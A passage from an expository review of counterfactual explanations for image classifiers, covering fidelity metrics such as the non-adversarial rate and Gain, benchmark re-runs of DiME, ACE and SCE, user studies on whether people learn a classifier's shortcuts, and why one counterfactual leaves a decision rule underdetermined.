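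Ordinary measures of fit would not have revealed these errors, because an equation can match a classifier's outputs closely and still put the boundary in the wrong place. In one experiment on income data, CLEAR's equations had an average adjusted $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, and classified 98% of inputs correctly, but only 59% of the estimated crossings were within 0.25 of the true ones.

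Changing one feature at a time doesn't work for pixels. In the linear portrait example, no single pixel value could have moved the score far enough to flip the class. In *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021), White, Ngan and colleagues therefore adapted the method to larger parts of an image. They studied a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a GAN produced a healthy version, and the program divided both pictures into matching segments. It then replaced every combination of up to four segments with their healthy counterparts, which makes 793 images for 12 segments. Finally, it fitted an equation to the classifier's outputs for these images.

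In one X-ray, replacing four segments flipped the classification to "healthy". The equation predicted a disease probability of 0.08, and the classifier gave 0.09. Of the 95 X-rays tested, 17% flipped after one replacement, 78% needed two to four, and 5% didn't flip with four or fewer. The equation describes only how the classifier responds to these segments and replacements, so it covers a tiny part of the boundary in pixel space.

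Within that limit, the equation can correct a misleading counterfactual. A viewer shown the X-ray that needed four replacements might conclude that the classifier had relied on the four segments in combination. According to the equation, either of two segments would have been enough by itself for a prediction of disease. Putting one of them back into the healthy version raised the predicted probability of disease from about 0.01 to more than 0.99. White and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in 17% of the X-rays.

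## Whether the edit shows the classifier or the image generator

White and colleagues separated the effects of different X-ray segments by putting segments back and rerunning the classifier. Most methods stop at the first image that changes the class, which shows only that the edit as a whole was enough. The classifier and the image generator both shaped that edit, and the finished image doesn't show which changes the classifier responded to.

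### How a realistic edit can mislead

Take two imaginary classifiers that sort portraits into "blond" and "not blond". Let $h$ run from 0 for dark hair to 1 for blond hair, let $m$ run from 0 for no makeup to 1 for heavy makeup, and let a positive score mean "blond":

$$f_A = 2h - 1 \qquad\qquad f_B = h + \tfrac{5}{3}m - 1$$

Classifier A ignores makeup and classifier B uses it. Suppose a generative model has learned from portraits in which blond hair and makeup usually occur together, so that one latent coordinate $z$ controls both, with $h = z$ and $m = 0.6z$. Both classifiers then give a score of $2z - 1$ to every picture along this coordinate, so a search along it returns the same counterfactual for both, with blonder hair and more makeup. A portrait with $h = 0.6$ and no makeup would distinguish the classifiers, because A gives it 0.2 and B gives it −0.4, but moving $z$ can't produce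 that portrait.

For classifier A, the change in makeup came entirely from the generator. Generators can also add unrelated changes, such as DiME's background differences, or leave out a shortcut that was missing from their training data, such as a watermark.

Even with a perfect generator, an edit could misrepresent how the classifier responds to faces in general. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's score can vary erratically among realistic images as well as noisy ones. A slight, natural-looking change in shading might therefore flip the class because of an accident in one network's weights.

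### A frozen editor

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues raised a similar objection to classifier-guided diffusion models in *V-CECE* (2025). In their example, Stable Diffusion adds a blob that resembles a bus, and the classifier changes its decision. A viewer would conclude that buses matter to the classifier, but the classifier may have reacted only to a shift in pixel values.

V-CECE keeps the classifier's gradient out of the editing. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion with frozen weights and no training on the classifier's dataset. V-CECE argues that an editor trained on that dataset would absorb its statistical biases, making the counterfactuals look better than they should.

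The edit begins as a list of objects to insert, delete or replace. A program compares the objects labelled in the original scene with those in a scene from the target class, and finds the smallest change that turns the first set into the second. Replacing an object counts as a larger change the further apart the two objects' names are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The editor then makes one change at a time, and the classifier labels each new picture, until the predicted class changes or every edit on the list has been made.

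Spanos and colleagues tried this on driving scenes that a classifier labels "stop" or "move". With DenseNet-121, a standard image network, V-CECE flipped 85–89% of the classifications, depending on the order of the edits, and needed about five edits on average. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that also accepts images, it flipped 97–98% and needed two or three edits. In one scene, removing a car that blocked the road changed Claude's answer. DenseNet's answer changed only after six edits, by which time the picture had also lost a pavement and a building and gained a halo.

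Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that DenseNet doesn't classify such scenes by concepts that people would use. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Volunteers judged only 60% of DenseNet's counterfactuals free of visible faults, compared with 81% of Claude's, so, as with the blob, it is unclear whether DenseNet responded to the intended change or to a fault such as the halo. A frozen editor makes comparisons fairer because its biases are the same for every classifier, but a classifier that is sensitive to editing faults will still appear not to use concepts such as cars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also specified where new objects should go and what should appear behind deleted ones, which may have favoured it as a classifier.

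V-CECE also tests only the objects on the list. If a classifier relies on a watermark or a colour cast that nobody has labelled as an object, no edit will target it.

### Measuring fidelity

A flip rate counts every flip equally, so it can't reveal any of these problems. Bender and colleagues therefore proposed several other measures in June 2025.

The non-adversarial rate tests whether a flip depends on one network's weights. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, starting from different random weights, which is known as distillation. They then give the copy every counterfactual that flipped the original classifier:

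$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals that flip both networks}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the original classifier}}$$

If the classifier relies on a watermark, a good copy of it will too, and an edit to the watermark should flip both models' predictions. An edit that exploits an accident of the original's weights will probably fail on the copy. The rate can mislead when flips are rare. In one test ACE scored 100% but had flipped only 3.4% of the images.

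Sparsity measures whether an edit changes one recognisable feature or many. A separate network estimates attributes such as smiling, hair colour and age before and after the edit. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes, then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of the other changes}}{\text{largest change}}$$

with all changes taken as absolute values. An edit that changes smiling by 4 and three other attributes by 0.4 each scores 0.9, and one that changes all four equally scores 0.

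To measure diversity, the researchers make two counterfactuals of the same image and calculate $1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$. The result is 0 if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if they change no attributes in common.

These measures can be calculated for any classifier, but the researchers can test more directly when they already know what the classifier uses. They created Square for such a test. It is a set of artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background, and the correct label depends on the square's brightness. In the training pictures, the background's brightness nearly always agrees with the label, and the classifier learns to use the background instead of the square because it covers far more pixels. A faithful counterfactual should therefore change the background.

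The dominant rate compares how often the counterfactuals change the feature that the classifier mainly uses with how often that feature decides its predictions. On Square, DiME scored 0%, FastDiME 7% and ACE 37%. Methods that favour small changes tend to avoid changing the background because it has so many pixels. This is dangerous because an engineer who saw changes only in the small square would conclude that the classifier had learned the right rule.

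### Retraining on counterfactuals

The last measure, Gain, tests whether counterfactuals contain enough information to repair a classifier. It uses a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced. ("Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is a common name for a classifier that relies on a shortcut.) The procedure has four steps:

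1. A program makes counterfactuals of the training images.
2. A teacher compares each one with its original and decides whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did, the counterfactual is "true". If only something else changed, it is "false".
3. The program adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

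Delzer and Bender's portrait with the bolder watermark, for example, would be added to the training data with the label "not smiling". After enough such examples, the watermark no longer predicts the label. The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, labelled with their new class, but the October 2026 version discards them.

The teacher can be a person, but in most experiments it is an "oracle", a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) replaced the teacher's judgement with random decisions to test whether it was needed. The retrained classifier then did no better than chance on Square, whereas human and oracle teachers both improved it, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having more pictures.

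Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes, measured on test images without the shortcut:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

If accuracy rises from 51.1% to 94.5%, the Gain is 43.4/48.9, or 89%. A negative value means that retraining made the classifier worse.

One advantage of Gain is that its final step counts correct answers on real test data. But it measures how useful counterfactuals are for one kind of repair, not their fidelity. For example, a counterfactual that correctly shows a smile classifier responding to the mouth counts as a true counterfactual, so the current procedure discards it and it adds nothing to the Gain.

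### SCE's smoothed copy and its locks

Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to do well on these criteria. Like ACE, it uses a diffusion model to keep edits realistic, but it doesn't follow the original classifier's gradient.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the score be

$$f(x) = 1 - x + 0.2\sin(30x)$$

and let the class change when the score falls below zero. The overall trend is downwards, but small waves cover it. At $x = 0$ the slope is $-1 + 6 = 5$, so a search that tries to lower the score moves left and gets stuck near $x = -0.05$, with a score of 0.85. The average slope over a whole wave is −1 everywhere. A search that follows this average moves right instead and flips the class near $x = 0.95$.

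SCE trains a smoother copy of the image classifier, because averaging the original's gradient over many nearby images would take too much computation. The copy is trained to match the original on blended and adversarially altered images, and is built from components whose output changes gradually. The search follows the copy's gradient but stops only when the original classifier changes its prediction.

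At each step, SCE also restores the original pixels outside the regions that changed most. To obtain a second counterfactual, it locks the features that the first one altered. If the first edit changed the mouth, the second has to flip the class another way. On ordinary smiling portraits, this produced one counterfactual that covered the smile with heavy makeup. Bender and Morik (2026) note in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* that SCE has difficulty making more than two counterfactuals per image because it blocks every region it has already changed.

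The researchers tested the method on Square by removing one component at a time. Removing smoothing had the largest effect, cutting the flip rate from 100% to 2%. Removing the diffusion model lowered the non-adversarial rate from 96% to 41%. Removing the locks cut diversity from 96% to 7% but lowered the Gain only from 93% to 90%, so repairing this simple classifier did not require varied counterfactuals.

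### The June 2025 benchmark

The watermark test used CelebA portraits with a copyright tag in one corner that was correlated with smiling. All values in the table are percentages. The third column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all attempts that flipped both the classifier and its copy.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
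| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 37.8 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 69.6 |

DiME had the second-highest flip rate, close behind the first, but about seven in eight of its flips failed on the copy, and retraining on its counterfactuals removed almost none of the classifier's errors. ACE flipped far fewer images but was much more useful. DiME's weakness depends on the task, since 91% of its flips carried over on ordinary portraits without the tag.

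SCE's perfect score calls for some caution, because the same researchers designed the method and the measures. SCE searches with one distilled copy of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate tests the result on another. The other methods follow the original network's gradient, so their searches resemble the test less. When the classifier was a vision transformer, a different type of network, SCE's rate fell to 64%, not far above ACE's 55%.

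A flip that carries over doesn't have to be meaningful either. A pattern that changes the prediction of every network trained on the same data would pass the copy test without changing anything a person recognises. Bender and a partly different team acknowledged this in October 2026, when they repeated and extended the benchmark. In a test with blond hair, 96.5% of SCE's flips carried over, but a random sample of 16 portraits showed that SCE often flipped the prediction by painting masks and textures on the faces. The June result is therefore good evidence that SCE's flips don't depend on one set of weights, but weaker evidence that its edits show recognisable features.

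### The same benchmark a year later

The Gain figures for Square changed drastically in the re-run. Between the original run and the re-run, the team published two other sets of results. The October 2025 row below is calculated from the accuracies that Bender and colleagues reported, and the January 2026 row comes from Bender and Morik. The ± values show the spread over four runs with different random seeds.

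| Gain on Square (%) | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
| October 2025 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 88.8 |
| January 2026 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 88.8 |
| October 2026 | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 38.8 ± 38.8 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

Several parts of the protocol changed between the first and last rows. In June 2025 the researchers adapted a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs to Square, while in October 2026 they trained it from scratch. The early figures are plain accuracy on test images without the shortcut. The later ones average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class and background, though this makes little difference if the groups are equally large. The re-run also allowed every method 800 training and 200 validation counterfactuals, with one round of retraining. Before counterfactuals reached the teacher, a filter removed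 any that hadn't changed the classifier's prediction, looked unrealistic, or came from an image the classifier had originally got wrong.

Like the October experiment, the January 2026 experiment already used a classifier trained from scratch, accuracy averaged over groups, and a shortcut that agreed with the label in 98% of the training images. DiME's Gain was still zero in January, so these three choices can't explain the jump by themselves. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, because DiME's Gain varied by only 3.5 points across the four seeds.

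That leaves the filter, the budget or some unreported change in the code as possible explanations for the jump. The re-run doesn't show which is right, but it suggests how the filter could be responsible. Only 8% of the images had a DiME counterfactual that flipped both networks, and the researchers remark that a few reasonable examples may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. If the filter removed most of the useless counterfactuals, the few good ones could have had much more influence on retraining.

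ACE's Gain averaged 38.8 with a spread of 38.8, which is what four runs would give if two had a Gain of zero and two had a Gain of about 78. A researcher who tried only one seed could have reported that ACE was useless or that it was better than DiME.

SCE came first on Square every time, so that result is fairly secure, but the order of the other three methods is not. DiME was second in June 2025, joint last in the next two sets of results and then second again, with a lead over FastDiME smaller than the variation between seeds. SCE's advantage also depends on the dataset. On the watermarked portraits, SCE was far ahead in June, but the October 2025 accuracies imply a Gain of about 58% for both SCE and ACE. On blond hair, SCE's Gain in the 2026 re-run was 23.4%, from a single seed, compared with 35.5% for DiDAE, a newer method from the same group that edits one learned feature at a time.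 Square suits SCE especially well because its two features occupy separate parts of the picture.

A ranking of these methods is therefore not very informative unless it is based on several seeds, several datasets and the full retraining protocol. A replication by researchers who designed none of the methods would be even more convincing.

### Whether measures of realism agree

*Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside this group, compared five older methods and found a similar problem with measures of plausibility, which estimate how realistic a counterfactual is. The tests used handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with nine network architectures and every possible target class.

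They compared three measures. IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class. It divides the target-class autoencoder's error in reconstructing the counterfactual by the original-class autoencoder's error. A low value suggests that the counterfactual resembles the target class. The second measure is the structural similarity between the counterfactual and real images of the target class. The third, Moran's I, comes from geography and measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. It is close to 1 for smooth pictures and close to 0 for random noise.

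The measures hardly agreed. The rank correlation between IM1 and structural similarity was 0.014 for digits and −0.066 for photographs, where 0 means no relationship. Moran's I agreed slightly better with structural similarity, with correlations of 0.26 for digits and 0.17 for photographs. The correlations for each dataset come from more than 12,000 counterfactuals, so a small sample can't explain the weak agreement.

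The disagreement affects which method appears best. The alibi-Proto-CF method, which pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class, had the best average IM1 on both datasets and the worst average Moran's I. In one case it turned a 7 into a 3 but left a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Its developers also proposed IM1, and the method uses an autoencoder, so this is another case of a method doing well on its designers' own measure.

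How often a method succeeds also depends on the target class. When Kareem and colleagues tested PIECE, a GAN-based method, on the digits, it reached 27% of the requested target classes, but it reached at least one for 79% of the images. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 7 into a 6 in 9%. A benchmark that tested only easy pairs would make PIECE look much more reliable than it is. Some failures came from time limits and faults in the published code rather than from the ideas behind the methods.

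None of these measures involves the classifier, so even if they agreed better, they would not show whether an edit reveals what the classifier uses. The two imaginary hair classifiers have the same counterfactual, so any score based on the picture alone is the same for both, even though the added makeup affects only one of them.

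## Whether people learn what a classifier relies on

A counterfactual that changes only the features a classifier uses is still of little help if viewers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Only experiments with people can show whether they do, and such experiments are uncommon. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 36 included any test with users.

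### A test with known answers

Sixt and colleagues ran one of the most careful of these experiments. They needed to know the right answers in advance, so they used artificial animals whose features they controlled completely. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of the body, and a "Stretchy" has the same pair moved outwards.

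In some pictures the legs are halfway between the two classes' usual positions, so they don't reveal the class. The animal's colour then gives some information, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Stretchies also tend to have rounder blocks, but only when their legs already identify them. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

A classifier trained on such pictures might not use all these clues, so Sixt and colleagues changed one feature at a time and recorded how the classifier's score changed. They also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the score that a straight-line relationship with the feature explains. A value near 1 means changing the feature moves the score in a predictable direction, and a value near 0 means the direction is random. They expected participants to call a feature relevant if changing it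 moved the score in a consistent direction.

The 240 participants all had an academic degree. They watched short training videos, passed comprehension tests, and then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues divided them equally into three groups:

- The counterfactual group saw rows of pictures, each showing one animal changing gradually as its score moved from one class towards the other.
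- The grid group saw 50 unedited pictures in five columns, sorted by score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The concept group saw sets of pictures with highlighted regions, which an algorithm had grouped by the activity they caused inside the network.

Two annotators then excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table compares the first two groups. Its posture row shows how the classifier responds to bending the animal.

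| Feature | Right answer | Predictions flipped | Typical change in score | $R^2$ | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | relevant | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% |
| Animal colour | relevant | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | relevant | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | irrelevant | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% |
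| Posture | irrelevant | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Overall, the counterfactual group answered 84.5% of questions correctly and the grid group 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.44). The concept group answered 32% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The exclusions may have favoured the counterfactuals slightly. The annotators removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the grid group. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, the people they confused most would be missing from the results.

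The groups differed significantly on legs, colour and background. Sixt and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, but they corrected for the number of tests. The counterfactual group's advantage on colour makes sense because the classifier's use of colour is only a tendency. Many participants expected every picture to fit the rule, and one member of the grid group dismissed colour because both kinds of animal came in both colours. A counterfactual makes the tendency easier to see by showing the same animal becoming redder as its score moves towards Stretchy.

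### Why a faint change can mislead

The counterfactual group did worse on the background because the edits changed it only slightly. Sixt and colleagues measured the changes with a second network trained to estimate each feature's value from a picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across a row of counterfactuals, the legs changed by an average of 0.662, the block shape by 0.624, the animal's colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045.

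In their written answers, 29 people said they saw no change in the background and therefore called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a faint change. Of these, 9 thought it too slight to matter and 12 concluded that the classifier used the background. Only 13 of the 62 people in this group got the background wrong, so the faint change probably accounts for nearly all the errors.

Their mistake was reasonable, because people expect the differences in a counterfactual to be meaningful and this one kept appearing. "The background color changes in every case," one participant wrote. Although the change was faint, even a faint change can matter, because a feature's effect on the score depends on both how much it changes and how sensitive the classifier is to it. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of one feature and by 20 for each unit of another, a change of 0.5 in the first has the same effect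 as a change of 0.05 in the second. The 9 people who ignored the slight change were right here, but the same reasoning would have led them to overlook a faint watermark even if the classifier relied on it.

The grid avoids this problem because it shows red and blue backgrounds in all five columns, which lets a viewer see that the background has no consistent relationship with the score. A counterfactual can show that a feature is irrelevant only by leaving it exactly as it was, which image generators seldom do. One remedy is to restore the original background and run the classifier again.

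The word "irrelevant" is also somewhat ambiguous. Changing the background typically moved the score by 0.52, almost as much as changing the block shape did, but in no consistent direction. Someone who called the background relevant was therefore wrong about the classifier's general tendency but right about some individual pictures.

An unhelpful explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Some also saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the pictures but contained no information about the classifier. They predicted its decisions less accurately than people who saw no heatmaps.

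### A planted fault in a driving classifier

Zemni and colleagues used a similar prediction task to test OCTET, their method for moving and restyling objects in street scenes. They trained a classifier to decide whether a car could turn right, and deliberately made it faulty so that cars on the left side of the road could affect its decision as well as cars on the right.

Zemni and colleagues asked 40 volunteers who knew about deep learning to study 16 scenes each, along with the classifier's decisions. Half of the volunteers also saw a counterfactual for every scene. All 40 then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new scenes, without counterfactuals. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions of each kind, so knowing how to drive would not have helped.

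The people who had seen counterfactuals predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the others. Thirteen of the 20 also discovered the fault, mentioning the left side when they described the classifier's behaviour. Nobody in the other group mentioned it, and some of them blamed yellow lines or a car close in front.

Seven of the 20 people shown counterfactuals (35%) still missed the fault. The group was small, so the share who would find it in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The scoring was also crude, since it counted anyone who used the word "left" as having found the fault. But the result shows that even specialists can miss information that is present in a set of counterfactuals. Zemni and colleagues make the same point against benchmarks that use a neural network to check whether a bias is visible.

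OCTET's result looks much better than that of Sixt and colleagues, but the comparison groups were very different. OCTET's comparison group saw only 16 scenes with yes-or-no decisions, while Sixt and colleagues' grid group saw 50 pictures sorted by score. OCTET's counterfactuals clearly helped more than a short list of decisions, but we don't know whether they would have helped more than a large set of street scenes sorted by score.

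Newer user studies don't settle whether people learn what a classifier relies on, because they measure how people judge the reports or images they are shown. *DEXTER* (2025), which produces written reports about a classifier, had 100 online workers rate how well its reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. The workers saw finished reports, so the study doesn't show whether they could have found the bias from pictures. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) reports that people preferred its edits as more meaningful and subtle. An earlier study of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE) also measured only image quality. Its 20 participants found meaningful features of the target class in 62% of the images.

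Such ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether people understand. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not help people predict the right advice, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

### Learning about the classes instead

Counterfactuals can also teach people to tell similar classes apart. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 26 machine learning graduate students, using photographs of birds. In each session, a student used nine training pictures to learn to distinguish two species, then identified five more pictures from memory. After a wrong answer in training, some students saw which regions the counterfactual method would swap between the two birds. Others saw a heatmap, and the rest were told only that they were wrong.

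Students who saw the swapped regions identified 78.8% of the test birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for those who saw heatmaps and 71.1% for those who saw neither. This is weak evidence that the swapped regions helped, because the advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level and the advantage over heatmaps at 51%, both below the usual 95%. Delaney and colleagues estimate that the experiment needed more than 100 participants.

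Even a clear result would have shown only that the students learned about birds, not that they understood the classifier. A test of bird knowledge compares a student's answer with the true species, while a test of understanding the classifier compares it with the classifier's output. Goyal and colleagues' classifier was 79.4% accurate, so the correct answers to the two tests would differ for about one picture in five. This difference matters most when a classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, the portrait with a stronger watermark shows a viewer that the smile classifier relies on the watermark, but it doesn't teach them anything about smiles.

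Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues report much larger gains in learning about classes in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025). Thirty students learned to tell monarch butterflies from the very similar viceroys, and to tell apart two kinds of simulated black hole. One group of ten studied labelled pictures for three minutes. Another group spent one minute on these pictures and two on videos in which a picture changed into its counterfactual. Everyone then labelled 50 new pictures.

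| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Pictures and counterfactuals from an older editing method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Pictures and DIFFusion counterfactuals | 90.8% | 87.8% |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled pictures was statistically significant for both subjects, even though the groups were small. The older method's counterfactuals gave no benefit, so seeing pictures change from one class to the other was not enough on its own to help people learn.

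DIFFusion's edits do not come from a classifier's gradient. The method represents each picture as a list of numbers $c$ that describes its content, and averages these lists over each class. To edit a picture, it adds a multiple of the difference between the two averages:

$$\hat c = c + \omega\,(\bar c_{\text{target}} - \bar c_{\text{original}})$$

A diffusion model then produces the new picture from $\hat c$. Chiquier and colleagues use classifiers only to check that the class has changed. The edit therefore shows how the two sets of photographs differ on average, regardless of which differences a given classifier uses.

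The photographs can differ in ways unrelated to the classes themselves. Squirreltail grass grows in dry places, while Canada wild rye grows in humid ones. When Chiquier and colleagues turned images of one into images of the other, the background changed more than the plant, so a student might learn to recognise the habitat instead of the grass.

### Counterfactuals drawn by people

Delaney and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by having people make the counterfactuals. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had got wrong. For each digit, the students learned the classifier's answer and the correct one, then edited the image with a digital pen and eraser to help the classifier label it correctly. Half of the students were told to change as little as possible.

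The students made larger changes than three of the four computer methods in the comparison, including the search proposed by Wachter and colleagues. This was true even of the students told to change as little as possible, though they changed less than the others. They tended to turn an unclear 5 into a typical 5, while the computer methods often stopped near the decision boundary. The classifier gave the students' digits an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the computer methods. (Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' drawings of each digit before comparing them, which may have made the results look more typical than individual drawings were.)

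Five more people did the same with sketches of objects. When the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades, while the computer methods made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

Delaney and colleagues treat the human drawings as a standard for plausible explanations, and conclude that the smallest edit isn't the kind people would make. But the students didn't know what the classifier relied on, so their drawings reflect what a 5 looks like to a person rather than how this classifier recognises one. Similarly, someone asked to correct a portrait labelled "not smiling" wouldn't think to strengthen a watermark, even if the classifier relied on it. A method that imitates human edits could therefore produce convincing pictures that hide the classifier's shortcuts.

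### Shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have also used counterfactuals to find shortcuts that nobody planted. When DVCE edited pictures towards "white shark", it added the bars of a diving cage, and when it edited them towards "tench", a freshwater fish, it added human hands and faces. Edits towards "bee" added flowers but no bee, and edits towards "tiger cat", a kind of striped house cat, added a tiger's face.

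The DVCE paper looks for the causes in ImageNet's training images. Photographs of white sharks often include a diver's cage, and many photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish. Flowers often take up more of a bee photograph than the bee does. The "tiger cat" images include tigers, although ImageNet has a separate class for tigers.

This check shows that a classifier could have learned these associations, but not that the hands in a counterfactual came from the classifier being explained. DVCE's diffusion model and the robust classifier that helps steer its edits had also trained on ImageNet, so either could have learned that tench and hands go together. The bee example is more convincing because the edited picture contains flowers and no visible bee, yet the classifier becomes more confident that it shows a bee.

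In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein tested suspected shortcuts more directly. They edited photographs with Stable Diffusion to strengthen or weaken a feature inside the classifier that seemed to respond to the background, while keeping the main object nearly unchanged. Removing the sand from one photograph of a fiddler crab lowered the probability of "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.04, and removing the dry grass from one photograph of a prairie chicken lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.87 to 0.01.

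Augustin and colleagues also added a suspected shortcut to pictures of something else. Earlier work had linked "white shark" to a certain appearance of the water. When they gave the water around an alligator this appearance, the probability of "white shark" rose from 0.09 to 0.41, although the alligator was still visible and the picture showed no part of a shark. This suggests that the water alone can produce the wrong label, whereas in the crab example the right label seemed to depend on the sand. Both edits followed the network's own gradients, so they may have included other changes that affected the prediction.

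Real photographs avoid this weakness, and Augustin and colleagues used them to confirm another set of errors. They studied CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. They first generated pictures on which CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagreed as much as possible. CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". They then searched a large collection of internet images for similar ones, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them.

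Counterfactuals helped explain the bridge error, which affected 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts. When Augustin and colleagues edited photographs of misclassified bridges until CLIP labelled them "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed. They concluded that CLIP distinguishes the two classes by the arch's shape, when it should also consider whether the bridge is made of steel or stone.

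These discoveries show that experts can find real faults by examining edited pictures and following up what looks suspicious. Nobody knows how many faults those experts missed, because there is no complete list of ImageNet shortcuts to compare with.

When researchers suspect a shortcut, they can measure a classifier's reliance on it without needing anyone to notice a difference. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the diagnosis was linked, at ten different strengths, to the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers then generated a version of every test image with a different view and compared the classifier's predictions for the two. This showed a reliance on the view that did not show up in the accuracy figures. Because almost any change to a picture can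 shift a classifier's output, they also compared the results with a random control that involved no generative model.

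## Why counterfactuals for single images do not fix the decision rule

A viewer who reads a counterfactual correctly still learns the classifier's answer for only two images, the original and the altered version. The decision rule covers every image, and many different rules can give the same answers for those two.

### Four rules that fit the same pair

A hypothetical classifier labels animal photographs "wolf" or "not wolf" using only two features, snow and pointed ears. It labels a photograph with both features "wolf". Removing only the snow changes the label to "not wolf". This does not show that the classifier is just a snow detector, because a rule that requires both snow and pointed ears would give the same two labels.

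Two features give four kinds of photograph, and the pair settles the label for two of them. The other two kinds could have either label, so four rules remain:

| Rule for "wolf" | Snow and pointed ears | Pointed ears only | Snow only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | wolf | not wolf | wolf | not wolf |
| Snow and pointed ears | wolf | not wolf | not wolf | not wolf |
| Snow or no pointed ears | wolf | not wolf | wolf | wolf |
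| Both or neither | wolf | not wolf | not wolf | wolf |

Someone who believed that the classifier detected snow would expect it to label a spaniel in a snowy field "wolf". Spaniels have floppy ears, so this photograph has only the snow, and two of the four rules label it "not wolf".

With $n$ features that are each present or absent, there are $2^n$ kinds of photograph and $2^{2^n}$ possible rules. Each known label halves the number of rules, so an original and its counterfactual leave

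$$2^{2^n-2}$$

That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three, about a billion for five and about $4.5 \times 10^{307}$ for ten.

Knowing that a counterfactual is the smallest possible one can help. If the smallest edit that flips the class changes three features out of ten, every edit to one or two features must leave the class unchanged. We then know how the classifier labels 57 of the 1,024 kinds of photograph instead of two. But if changing one feature is enough, as with the snow, there is no smaller edit to rule out.

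### What prior knowledge adds

The count treats every rule as possible, although training makes some far more likely than others. A simple assumption can exclude many of them. If adding snow or pointed ears can never change "wolf" to "not wolf", only the rules "snow" and "snow and pointed ears" remain from the table. For five features, 7,581 of about 4.3 billion possible rules satisfy this kind of assumption. But the assumption doesn't follow from the counterfactual, so it needs separate justification.

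In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) made this dependence on prior knowledge precise. They take all the functions the classifier might be that give the original input its actual score, then narrow these to the functions for which the explanation is also valid. The explanation is informative if, with some probability, the smaller set allows fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample of inputs than the larger set.

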